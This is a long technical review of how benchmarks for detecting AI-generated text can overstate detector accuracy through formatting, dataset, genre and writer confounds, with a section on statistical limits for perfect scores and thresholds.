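Adding extra spaces between words affected more detectors. The HC3 detector's rate fell to 0.1%, and the rate for a detector based on GLTR, an early tool that ranks words by probability, fell from 62.6% to 45.8%. The GLTR-based detector was not trained on labelled texts, so it could not have learned to rely on formatting from a badly prepared dataset. The drop probably occurred because a language model assigns a low probability to a double space, which makes the text look less predictable and more human. The rates for the two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality, hardly changed.

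These edits show that detectors can be sensitive to formatting, but they don't show whether the original RAID texts contain a formatting confound. According to Voznyuk and Grabovoy, RAID's creators identified numbered lists in machine-written recipes and regular line breaks as possible cues, but estimated that their effect was small. The near-perfect formatting cue in the arXiv abstracts is therefore not typical of every benchmark. The audit covered only English scientific text, and formatting was the dominant cue in only three of its ten sets.

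Detectors can also learn to handle such edits. In a later competition on RAID, described by Dugan and colleagues, teams could use the code for the edits to prepare their training data. The best entries from the two leading teams caught 98.7% and 99.3% of the machine texts that had paragraph breaks added.

### Some models cannot see a line break

A neural detector can use line breaks only if its *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, keeps them. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps both line breaks and repeated spaces. The tokenizer of DeBERTa-v3, the version in the audit, discards line breaks and merges repeated spaces, so a wrapped abstract and an unwrapped copy become the same sequence of tokens.

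Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both models on each set of arXiv abstracts and tested them on other abstracts from the same set.

| Abstracts | Surface test | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

When Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalised the abstracts before training, RoBERTa's average score fell by 0.225, from nearly perfect to about 0.77. Most of its original lead over DeBERTa, which had scored poorly by comparison, came from its ability to detect the layout. Scores on such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence of which model is better at recognising machine writing.

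The words may contain more evidence than DeBERTa's low scores suggest. The vocabulary classifier, a much simpler program, scored 0.880 on the SemEval-2024 abstracts, compared with DeBERTa's 0.711. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained only one size of DeBERTa, for three passes through the data, and acknowledge that a larger or better-tuned model might do better.

The tokenizer also matters for methods that use a language model only to calculate probabilities. Shetty and colleagues scored their books with GPT-2, whose tokenizer keeps line breaks, so differences in how the human and machine books were cleaned could have affected their fingerprints.

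### What normalising can and cannot fix

The RoBERTa detectors trained on the original arXiv abstracts scored a macro-F1 of 0.333 on each of four test sets without the formatting cue. A detector gets this score on a balanced test if it gives every text the same label. With 500 texts in each class, F1 is 1,000/1,500, or 0.667, for the class it always assigns and zero for the other, which averages to 0.333. The detectors had learned to rely on wrapped lines, so they presumably labeled every text without them as machine-written. With a different threshold, they might still have done better than chance.

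Normalising the training texts raised the average score on these four sets to 0.652. Detectors trained on the COLING-2025 abstracts improved the most, by 0.411, and those trained on the M4 abstracts the least, by 0.197. The average is still poor, but it shows that the detectors learned something about the writing when they could not use line breaks.

Across all ten training sets, the benefit was much smaller. RoBERTa's average score on sets it had not trained on rose from 0.662 to 0.692, while its score on new texts from the set it had trained on fell from 0.981 to 0.907. The gap shrank by a third, but about 70% of that reduction came from the fall in the second score. The lower score is still useful, because the earlier one overstated what the detectors could do.

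Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried keeping the original formatting but giving less weight in training to texts that the surface test could already classify with confidence. In the arXiv sets that meant almost every text, so the detectors had practically nothing to learn from. On the SemEval-2024 abstracts, both RoBERTa and DeBERTa went back to giving every text the same label. The method helped slightly on sets where the surface test was less certain, such as GPABench2.

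The surface test did not predict which benchmarks produce detectors that fail elsewhere. Across the ten sets, the correlation between the surface-test score and the drop in performance on other sets was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten data points. Sets with higher surface-test scores did tend to have higher reversal rates for the HC3 detector, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

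This result seems to conflict with the drop to 0.333, but it has two likely explanations. First, detectors trained on one set of arXiv abstracts can do well on the other two, which have the same fault, and this raises their average. Second, detectors fail on new data for reasons unrelated to formatting. DeBERTa, which cannot detect line breaks, still scored 0.229 lower on unfamiliar sets, and normalising the texts barely changed that drop.

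### "Sure! Here is the abstract"

Chatbots often add a sentence before or after the text they were asked for, and dataset builders don't always remove it. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) searched the 56,000 machine texts in the DetectRL benchmark for such leftovers. They found possible cases in 20,325, including 98.5% of those by Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model. Most of the Claude texts began with a phrase like "Here is". Others were refusals, which the benchmark had stored as ordinary machine writing. PaLM, a Google model, refused 396 of 700 creative writing requests when the prompt included human examples.

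To test whether a detector would rely on these phrases, Dingfelder and Riess trained a RoBERTa detector on the Claude texts and their human counterparts. It was 99.9% accurate on ordinary test texts. When they added an opening containing the words "a 7 sentence abstract" to 560 human texts, the detector classified 492 of them as machine-written. A new detector, trained after they removed the leftovers from the training data, made this mistake only 16 times.

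However, cleaning the data did not help the detector with unfamiliar text. Dingfelder and Riess trained one detector on the original Claude abstracts and another on cleaned ones, then tested both on other subjects and models. The first had an AUC of 0.878 and the second about 0.85. Few of the other models' texts had such openings, so the first detector must also have learned other signs of machine writing. A detector that relies heavily on a shortcut when it is available can still work without it, although the RoBERTa detectors trained on wrapped abstracts could not.

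Asking a model to leave out such phrases isn't enough. For *LLM-DetectAIve* (2024), researchers told models to output only the requested text, but some answers still began with "Sure!" or "Here is the paraphrased text:", which the researchers had to delete. Dugan and colleagues revised their prompts over two rounds of manual checks and still could not remove every comment of this kind from RAID. Newer models can leave other traces. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), three essays by Kimi K2.5 began with the model's reasoning, which the researchers removed.

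### Length, cut-off endings and duplicates

Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than a dozen detection datasets in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* and found large differences in length between human and machine texts. In HC3, the median machine text was 2.4 times as long as the median human one. In MGTBench, the human texts were 2.4 times as long as the machine ones. A detector that learned from HC3 that long texts come from machines would tend to mislabel texts in MGTBench.

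Length accounts for some of the high scores in the audit. In the M4 peer reviews, the median human review has 2,173 words and the median machine review 1,026, and length alone gives an AUC of 0.78. In the SemEval-2024 peer reviews, the medians are 197 words for human reviews and 238 for machine reviews, and length gives an AUC of only 0.54.

But a difference in length may also be a real habit of a model. Dugan and colleagues did not tell models how much to write, because they wanted the texts to resemble those in real use. GPT-3's texts averaged 186 tokens and Llama 2's 404, compared with 379 for the human texts. However, a user can change the length with a few words in the prompt, so a detector that relies on length is easy to evade.

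Cutting all texts to the same length can create a new cue. If only one class contains texts that stop in the middle of a sentence, a detector can separate the classes by the missing full stop. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) avoided this by cutting each text at the first sentence break after 150 words, so the texts differed little in length and all ended with a complete sentence.

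Duplicate texts had little effect on detection scores. M4 stores each human arXiv abstract about five times, once for each model, so its 15,000 human entries contain only about 3,000 different abstracts. A random split can put copies of the same abstract in both the training and the test data, so a detector could label an abstract correctly because it had seen it in training. Voznyuk and Grabovoy repeated their tests with all near-copies kept on the same side of the split, and average scores fell by only 0.005 for RoBERTa and 0.006 for DeBERTa. The duplicates still make the human sample look about five times as large as it is.

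Gritsai and colleagues concluded more broadly that every dataset in their survey failed at least one quality check. For two of the checks, they replaced most of a text's words with synonyms or shuffled most of its sentences, then measured how far its embedding moved. They expected human and machine texts to move by similar amounts in a good dataset. But if people and models write differently, these changes may also move their texts by different amounts. Failing one of these two checks therefore doesn't show that anyone prepared the texts badly. The line breaks and leftover phrases are much better evidence of that.

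### Preparing both classes alike

The most direct way to prevent these faults is to put human and machine texts through the same steps. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* standardised quotation marks and spacing in the same way for student and model essays. Some steps, however, apply mainly to human texts or mainly to machine texts. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) describes removing web addresses, emojis and article dates from human texts. *LLMTrace* (2025), which presents a collection of English and Russian texts, describes filtering out refusals and the symbols that chatbots use for headings and bold type.

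Cleaning only one class of texts can itself create a difference between the classes. After simple search patterns removed too much or too little from the machine texts in DetectRL, Dingfelder and Riess had GPT-4.1 mini clean them again. They told it to delete only the leftovers, but any other change it made would appear only in the machine texts.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend normalising texts before release and publishing the surface test's score with every dataset. The test needs few resources and would have exposed the line breaks in M4. But it ignores the words, so it could miss a leftover phrase. A high score also doesn't always mean something is wrong, since on GPABench2 it reflected a real difference in word length.

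Normalising can also remove evidence of authorship. The headings and bullet points that helped Modarres and colleagues tell models apart came from the models themselves. A long dash that a model wrote is also part of its style, unlike a line break that a website added. Once a dataset is finished, a model's own formatting can be hard to distinguish from formatting added later, unless the dataset's creators kept the original files and recorded every change.

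## Can the choice of human and machine texts make the split look cleaner than it is?

Yes, because even when both classes are prepared identically, they may differ in period, genre, subject or the skill of the writers, and a detector can score well by learning those differences. Researchers can also raise the score by choosing machine texts that are unusually easy to recognise.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) gives an extreme case with a corpus of 1,882 Russian documents, which combines archived human texts from before 2022 with new texts by models from four families. A program given only each document's source, not its text, separated the two classes with a median AUC of 1.0000. A detector's perfect score on this corpus therefore could not show that it had recognised authorship, though the result doesn't prove that detectors recognise the source. Kirichenko also reviewed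 73 studies and found that researchers mostly use whatever human texts are available, without controlling the conditions in which people wrote them.

### Old human texts and new machine texts

Many researchers use human texts from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, because no chatbot could have written them. The machine texts are newer, so the two sets can differ in the dates and events they mention. Over longer periods, spelling and vocabulary change too. A detector that has learned to recognise old texts will do well on such a benchmark but may fail on human text written today.

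Desai and colleagues tested whether chatbots rely on dates. In 9.5% of its explanations for wholly human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text was written before language models existed. On texts with human ideas and machine prose, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4% when it made this argument.

They then changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four verdicts about the prose and four about the ideas, no more than they changed when judging the same text twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 29 of its verdicts about ideas from human to AI. So the best models don't depend on explicit dates. They may still use other signs of age, since the test left each text's events and vocabulary unchanged. The age gap between the human and machine texts can exceed a century when the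 human texts are old books, as in the experiment by Shetty and colleagues.

### Recent texts of uncertain origin

Recent human texts avoid this gap, but some of them may be machine-written, which would make the split look less clean than it is. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 5% of new Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated. If 5% of the "human" texts in a benchmark came from a model, a detector that never made a mistake would appear to have a false positive rate of 5%. Its AUC would be 0.975 instead of 1, because a mislabelled machine text would score higher than a correctly labelled one about half the time.

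Using a detector to remove machine texts from the human group tends to make the split look cleaner. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 news articles that were newer than all the models in their study, and used Pangram to decide which were human. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram had labelled human. Some of the flagged articles may be machine texts that Pangram missed. But any human articles that Pangram wrongly flagged were left out of the human group, and those may be the ones most likely to confuse other detectors too.

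An early date doesn't guarantee that a text is entirely human-written either. Desai and colleagues excluded some pre-2022 web texts from their main count of false positives because someone had later added AI-written summaries to them.

### Texts that a model knows by heart

Some detectors label famous old texts as machine-written. Pangram gives the Bible, the Declaration of Independence and *Frankenstein* as examples of texts that perplexity-based detectors get wrong. Such texts appear so often in training data that language models can predict almost every word. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is about 1.01, lower than for almost any machine-written text. Pangram measured the Declaration's perplexity with GPT-2 and found that it was low throughout and lowest in the first sentence, which people quote most often.

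Pangram sells a different kind of detector, so it has an interest in publicising this failure. But Edward Tian, who created the rival detector GPTZero, gave the same explanation after it flagged the US Constitution, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) give a more formal explanation in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*. Membership inference means working out whether a text was in a model's training data. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the best test for this is also the best test for detecting machine text. The test is a likelihood ratio, which is the text's probability under the model divided by its probability in human writing.

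The proof assumes a model that has learned its training data perfectly, so the probability it gives a text equals that text's share of the data. Suppose we would expect only 0.001 copies of an unusual text in the training data. If it appears there once, the ratio of actual to expected copies is 1,000. The text then looks like both training data and the model's own output, although a person wrote it.

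Real models usually go through their training data only once and learn it imperfectly, so the effect should be much weaker for an obscure book than for the Declaration. Still, when Koike and colleagues ranked methods for detecting machine text and for identifying training data, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.7. Binoculars, designed for the first task, was also the best at the second. These experiments support the idea that the two tasks share a signal, but they don't measure how often detectors flag famous texts.

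Famous human texts make a perplexity-based detector look worse than it would on ordinary writing. They could make a trained classifier or a chatbot look better, because it might recognise a classic and label it human without judging the style. *Scanning for Pangram errors* raises this possibility for Pangram and suggests testing the detector on old printed books that were never online. Desai and colleagues tested the chatbots on 200 stories that postdate the models' training data. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction, so recognition probably explains little of the chatbots' success.

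### Genre and subject

Suppose 80% of the human texts in a dataset are restaurant reviews and 20% are recipes, while the machine texts have the opposite mix. A program that labels every review "human" and every recipe "machine" will be right 80% of the time using only the type of text. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* warns that high scores on familiar data may come from telling datasets apart in this way.

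The genre of the human texts can also matter when the machine texts stay the same. Janga and Zhan tested a detector that, at a single threshold, wrongly flagged far more encyclopedia texts than news texts. A benchmark with only news would have made it look much safer. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* tested a public detector from the company Fakespot on Kazakh text. The detector wrongly flagged 25.5% of human passages overall and 33.3% of student reports and essays. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a study in which literature reviews in academic papers were especially prone to false positives, presumably because they are formulaic. Pangram's own *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* lists recipes and poetry as its detector's weakest areas.

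Researchers can separate subject from wording by asking people to write up a machine's ideas. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's plot. In a small sample, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon correctly judged these stories to be human-written every time, and Pangram did 96% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 56% of the time, compared with 86% for texts whose ideas were also human. The best detectors appear to respond to the wording, while DeepSeek is more easily misled by the subject.

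### The writers' first language and skill

The best-known example of detectors responding to writing skill instead of authorship is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which detectors wrongly flagged many essays by non-native English speakers as machine-written. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025), which retells the study, adds that the detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. But the groups differed in more than first language, since the non-native speakers had written for an English proficiency test and the others were schoolchildren.

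In a second experiment in that study, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the non-native essays sound more native, and the share flagged as AI-generated fell from 61.3% to 11.6%, as Schnell recounts. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, detectors flagged more of them. Those early detectors were reacting to simple vocabulary.

Later tests found a smaller and less consistent problem. The detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students, 10,664 of them by students still learning English. Most detectors were more likely to label English learners'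 essays as machine-written, but the effect was usually small.

Only four detectors showed an effect that was both statistically significant and large enough for Stowe and colleagues to consider meaningful. Two of those four ranked human and machine texts no better than chance in a separate test. Desklib, the most accurate detector, had an AUC of 0.994 in that test, and its average scores for learners and other students differed by only 0.001. Detectors with higher AUCs generally showed less bias.

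The effect may be stronger for non-white learners. Seven detectors were significantly more likely to flag their essays, compared with one for white learners. But the study had 9,443 essays by non-white learners and 1,221 by white learners, so a difference of the same size was less likely to reach significance in the smaller group.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared different versions of the same text instead of different groups of people. They used 135,389 documents by non-native speakers, before and after a professional editor polished the English. On originals from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple method based on token ranks. The 100% rate is probably due more to a badly placed threshold than to the writing.

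Editing reduced the false positive rate of the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The author and content were the same, so the change in style must have caused both shifts. More skilful human writing can therefore make the split look cleaner with one detector and messier with another.

The changes were smaller for documents from 2023 onwards, possibly because some authors had already polished their drafts with a chatbot. If so, some of these "human" originals were not entirely human-written.

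*BAID* (2025) found that detectors caught a smaller share of machine text when it was written in dialect or informal English. A benchmark with only standard, formal English may therefore overstate how much they catch.

### One prompt and a few models

The easiest way to collect machine text is to give one popular model a simple prompt and use its default settings. Epoch AI, a research group, tested commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words and on machine text from several kinds of prompt. The detectors caught nearly all the text from basic prompts but missed a substantial share when the prompt asked the model to imitate a particular style, especially in scientific writing. They rarely flagged human passages, so a benchmark with only basic prompts would have shown an almost clean split.

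Kirichenko gave the same models 45 tasks, each worded in three ways. One version was a neutral specification, and another told the model to avoid typical features of machine text. Four methods scored the results: a fixed index of style features, a trained classifier, a measure based on a language model's probabilities, and a chatbot acting as judge. Changing the wording lowered the average machine score on the first three methods and raised it on the fourth. A benchmark with a single prompt can therefore favour one method over another.

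The choice of model can matter even more. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran Fast-DetectGPT on part of the M4 benchmark. The detector's AUC was 0.990 on texts by ChatGPT but 0.550 on texts by BLOOMZ, barely better than guessing. Settings also make a difference. La Cava and Tagarelli found that texts generated at a higher temperature were harder to detect.

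### Wikipedia editing tasks

Most benchmarks ask models to write freely on a subject, but people often use models for narrower tasks. Quaremba and colleagues built TSM-Bench around four tasks that Wikipedia editors might give a language model: writing the first paragraph of a section, continuing a paragraph, summarising an article, and rewriting a biased passage in neutral language. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced 152,910 texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. For the two paragraph-writing tasks, the prompts included relevant source material and questions about the content of the human version.

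The table shows the accuracy of four existing detectors on English text by GPT-4o. "Whole article" means the prompt asked only for a Wikipedia article with a given title.

| Detector | Whole article | First paragraph | Continuation | Summary | Neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 97% | 56% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Desklib | 93% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 55% |
| RADAR | 92% | 61% | 58% | 54% | 55% |
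| e5-small | 98% | 68% | 68% | 70% | 56% |

The same detectors look excellent on free composition and poor on every editing task. A likely reason is that a model has fewer choices when the prompt supplies the facts and the format. Text from such prompts was closer to the human version in wording and meaning than text from a simple prompt. Badly placed thresholds don't explain the gap, because Binoculars still reached only 60.4% on English summaries when Quaremba and colleagues chose the best threshold for each task and model.

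Whole articles are also easier to classify than paragraphs or sentences because they are likely to be longer. Continuations and neutral rewritings build on human text, so they contain some real evidence of human authorship.

Detectors trained on these tasks did much better. Two fine-tuned classifiers averaged 90.9% on English summaries and 86.8% on first paragraphs. On neutral rewritings, they reached only 64.0% for single sentences but 79.7% for whole paragraphs. Summaries are therefore not inherently hard to detect, at least on Wikipedia, where opening summaries have a distinctive style that models don't fully reproduce.

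Training on easy texts did not prepare a classifier for harder ones. A classifier trained on whole English articles scored 100% on new articles of the same kind but 50.2% on a mixture of first paragraphs and summaries, where chance is 50%. One trained on the paragraphs and summaries scored 90.7% on new ones, 92.8% on whole articles, 88.8% on news and 87.5% on reviews. The contrast was much weaker in Vietnamese, where the classifier trained on whole articles still scored 75.8% on the editing tasks.

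The classifier trained on whole articles relied heavily on the symbols that mark headings, so formatting partly explains its failure. But accuracy also fell for the four existing detectors, which had not been trained on these articles.

The results from TSM-Bench fit an earlier finding on Russian text. Kirichenko cites a corpus in which detection was 99% accurate on freely generated text and 62.1% accurate on machine translations. But different models produced the two kinds of text, so the task may not explain the whole gap.

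### When a sign of machine writing points the other way

In a more extreme case, the same evidence points to machine text in one setting and human text in another. Gao and colleagues call this the *feature-inversion trap*. They took excerpts from seven authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Plato, and trained three base models further on each author's writing. Given the first 30 tokens of an excerpt, the models continued it in that author's style. In a separate test, larger models imitated bloggers when given a few of their posts.

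The table shows the AUC of four detectors that need no training on labelled texts.

| Detector | ChatGPT, ordinary text | GPT-4o, blog imitations | Llama 3.1 8B, literary imitations | Qwen3 4B, literary imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.990 | 0.576 | 0.332 | 0.087 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.938 | 0.417 | 0.366 | 0.092 |
| Lastde | 0.975 | 0.067 | 0.699 | 0.626 |
| Entropy | 0.264 | 0.634 | 0.552 | 0.762 |

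An AUC of 0.087 means that the human text got the higher machine score in about 91% of pairs, which is much worse than guessing. Fast-DetectGPT could still separate Qwen's imitations from the originals, but with the labels reversed. The entropy detector changed in the opposite direction, from worse than chance to fairly good.

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the variety of the imitations. Detectors like Fast-DetectGPT assume that human text is more varied and less predictable than machine text, but the imitations could be more varied and less coherent than the originals.

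To test this, they represented each text by numbers from inside GPT-2 and looked for a feature on which machine texts scored higher than human texts in the ordinary setting and lower in the literary one. Across 45 combinations of model and type of text, the gap between human and machine texts on this feature closely tracked the AUC of six of the seven detectors. They then shuffled the words of human texts into meaningless passages that differed mainly in this feature. The same six detectors still separated high-scoring passages from low-scoring ones, which is good evidence that these detectors rely on the feature.

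The choice of human texts may have contributed to the reversal. The works of Austen and Dickens probably appear many times in a language model's training data, so their prose may be unusually predictable to the model. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lastde also reversed on the blogs.

Changing only the human group can also reverse the direction of a difference between human and machine text. Kirichenko cites research in which either people or models appeared to have the more varied vocabulary, depending on the comparison group. A benchmark with one kind of human writer and one kind of machine text can't show such reversals, however large it is.

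### Too many easy cases

In *Beyond Easy Wins*, Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025) argue that benchmarks should include machine texts of graded difficulty. Their benchmark has 87,500 human texts from before 2021 and 612,500 rewordings of them by seven small open models. They then move the vocabulary of the machine texts step by step closer to that of human writing, which makes the texts harder to detect.

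They also object to AUC because it gives equal weight to all false positive rates, including rates nobody would accept in practice. Their alternative averages the detection rate over all false positive rates but halves the weight for every five-point increase in that rate. They multiply the result by a stability score, which falls from 1 to 0.5 if the false positive rate has a standard deviation of ten points across tests. A detector with a weighted average of 0.90 and that much instability would score 0.45.

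The weighting is sensible, but the stability score uses the best threshold for each test separately, whereas a real user would have to choose one threshold in advance. A detector could get a perfect stability score even if it needed a very different threshold for news than for reviews, as long as its false positive rate was the same at both.

Harder texts are also not necessarily more realistic. If most students who cheat submit a chatbot's output unedited, an easy benchmark may predict a detector's success quite well. Separate scores for easy and hard texts are more useful than one average, because the right mix of the two depends on who will use the detector and on which texts.

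### A matched design

The best way to avoid these confounds is to give people and models the same writing task under similar conditions. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, points out that standardised tests make this easier because the questions and time limits are fixed, supervisors watch the candidates, and many human answers are available.

Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, used a collection of essays in which 2,569 people, mostly Asian learners of English, answered the same two questions. For every human essay, each of 12 models wrote a counterpart from a prompt describing a writer's characteristics, such as gender, field of study and level of English. Even though the people and models answered the same questions, the writer's level of English and the role of English in the writer's country affected the accuracy of nearly all the detectors. But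 machine texts made up 92% of the collection, so the differences in accuracy may mostly reflect machine texts that the detectors missed, not human texts they wrongly flagged.

A fuller design would combine several precautions.

| Possible confound | Precaution | What the precaution cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Have people and models write in the same month | Whether people have already picked up habits from chatbots |
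| Genre and subject | Give both the same instructions, sources and length limit | Performance on other tasks |
| First language and skill | Recruit varied writers and report errors for each group | Performance on groups not in the sample |
| Hidden use of AI | Supervise the writing and record keystrokes | How people write when nobody is watching |
| Familiar texts | Use only new, unpublished writing | How detectors treat well-known texts |
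| Prompt and settings | Vary both, and include summaries and other narrow tasks | Prompts that nobody thought to test |
| Few models | Include models from many developers | Performance on future models |

Keystrokes help because people usually pause, go back and revise as they write. Hao notes that someone who copies out a finished text does this much less.

People and models write under different conditions even when they get the same instructions. A person asked to describe a difficult decision can remember one, while a model has to invent one. Asking the model to write like a particular kind of student narrows the gap, but the test then measures how well the model imitates rather than how it ordinarily writes.

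Matching can also remove some of the real differences between human and machine writing, for example if researchers keep only texts with the same sentence length and variety of vocabulary. They should match the conditions in which people and models write, not the style of the resulting texts.

This kind of design is practical for essays but much harder for books. Few researchers could supervise hundreds of novelists for a year each, so studies of whole books have to use existing ones, which differ in period, subject and fame.

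## What does a score of 100% say about the next text?

A perfect score puts an upper limit on how often a detector is likely to be wrong about further texts of the same kind. That limit can be very loose if the test had few independent cases, however well the researchers matched the human and machine texts. How far to trust the detector when it flags a text as machine-written also depends on how common machine-written texts are among those it checks, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

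### No errors in ten cases

Suppose a poor detector wrongly flags 20% of human texts. It classifies any one human text correctly with probability 0.8, so its chance of a perfect score on ten human texts is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

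| Independent cases, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

If the true error rate were above the limit, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. This is called 95% confidence. It differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what we knew about the detector before the test. For more than about 30 cases, the limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of cases, so showing that an error rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many cases. To show a false positive rate of at most 0.01%, the rate Hans and colleagues aim for, a detector would have to classify about 30,000 human texts without an error.

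The two kinds of error need separate limits. A perfect score on 1,000 machine texts and 10 human texts limits the miss rate to 0.3% but the false positive rate only to 26%. Reporting only the combined accuracy, 100% on 1,010 texts, hides this difference.

*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) applies a limit of this kind to websites with several sections, such as news, recipes and reviews. It requires the upper limit on a detector's false positive rate to be at most 1% in every section. With 1,000 human texts in a section, a detector passes with four errors, but five raise the limit to 1.05%. There were only 521 human reviews, so RADAR failed after wrongly flagging two of them, although these were its only errors on the 7,521 human texts in all sections. Its true rate on reviews may well be below 1%, but 521 reviews were too few to show it.

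### Many texts by the same author

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but texts by the same author usually are not. Suppose 5% of people write so much like a machine that a detector flags everything they write, and nothing by anyone else. A test on 300 texts by 300 people would almost certainly reveal the fault, since the chance of a perfect score is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. If the 300 texts came from ten people who wrote 30 each, the detector would get a perfect score 60% of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ is 0.60.

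In this example, the other 29 texts by each person add no information. In practice, a detector may flag some of a person's texts and not others, so 30 texts by one person count as more than one independent case but fewer than 30. We can't tell how many more from a test without errors. The cautious choice is to count authors. The book experiment by Shetty and colleagues had ten human authors, which gives a limit of 26%, however many chapters each of them wrote. This limit applies to a new author. Many texts by the same ten people can still show that the detector is reliable on those ten.

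The same caution applies to machine texts. A thousand books by eight models are a large sample of those models' writing, but they cover only eight models from which to predict how well the detector will work on a ninth.

Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, ran Pangram on 278 reading responses that students had written for a university course before ChatGPT appeared, and it labelled all of them human. If the responses were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false positive rate would be 1.1%. But some students may have written several responses. If the responses came from 60 students, for example, and Pangram always gave the same verdict on everything by one student, the limit would be 4.9%.

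Independence also matters when a detector splits one long document into windows. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* discusses a section of the 2026 NeurIPS conference that rejected 178 submissions, partly because the detector Pangram had flagged a large share of their windows. In the paper's test, Pangram labelled as AI-generated about 3% of peer reviews that a person had written and a model had only polished. Most of these reviews fit into a single window.

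Suppose a polished paper has 20 windows, each with a 3% chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance that Pangram falsely flags more than half of the windows is about two in a trillion. If the author's style leads Pangram to the same verdict on every window, the chance is still 3%. The true chance is probably somewhere in between, but the single-window reviews provide no evidence about where.

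### A perfect ranking without a threshold that works elsewhere

An AUC of 1 means some threshold separates the LLM test texts from the human ones without error, but that threshold may not work on other texts. The table shows invented scores for two kinds of writing.

| Texts | Human scores | Machine scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, used in the test | 0.02, 0.06, 0.11, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 | 1 |
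| Reports, seen later | 0.30, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52 | 0.61, 0.75, 0.88, 0.97 | 1 |

A developer who has only the essays might put the threshold at 0.28, halfway across the gap. That threshold classifies all eight essays correctly but wrongly flags all four human reports, so accuracy falls from 100% on the essays to 50% on the reports. The AUC stays at 1 for the reports because it depends only on the order of their scores. A threshold of 0.55 would work for the reports but miss one machine essay. No single threshold works for both, and the AUC for all 16 texts together is 0.95.

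In practice, false positive rates often change less than this. Cui and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of 3,000 human texts, then tried it on other human texts from the same eight sections. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 0.28% of them, nearly three times the target. Tang, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, 2026) set their own detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on one benchmark, and the rate was at most 6.95% on two others. The rate can change much more when the new texts differ more, as Janga and Zhan found for texts of different lengths.

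Chance also affects the threshold, because a developer sets it on a limited sample of human texts. Janga and Zhan randomly divided their texts 300 times into one group for setting the threshold and another for testing it. For Binoculars on 200-token texts, the false positive rate averaged 4.95%, close to the 5% target, but in 95% of the divisions it ranged from 3.2% to 6.75%. A user has only one threshold, so their false positive rate may miss the target even when the average is close to it.

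### Four detectors on everyday writing

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, August 2025) reports one of the most favourable tests of commercial detectors. The test used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote the same number of passages, on similar subjects and of similar length. The detectors were Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older open detector trained on GPT-2's text.

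The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with ranges covering the four models. The last column gives the miss rates when Jabarian and Imas instead adjusted each threshold to keep the false positive rate at or below 0.5%.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed | Missed with false positives capped at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
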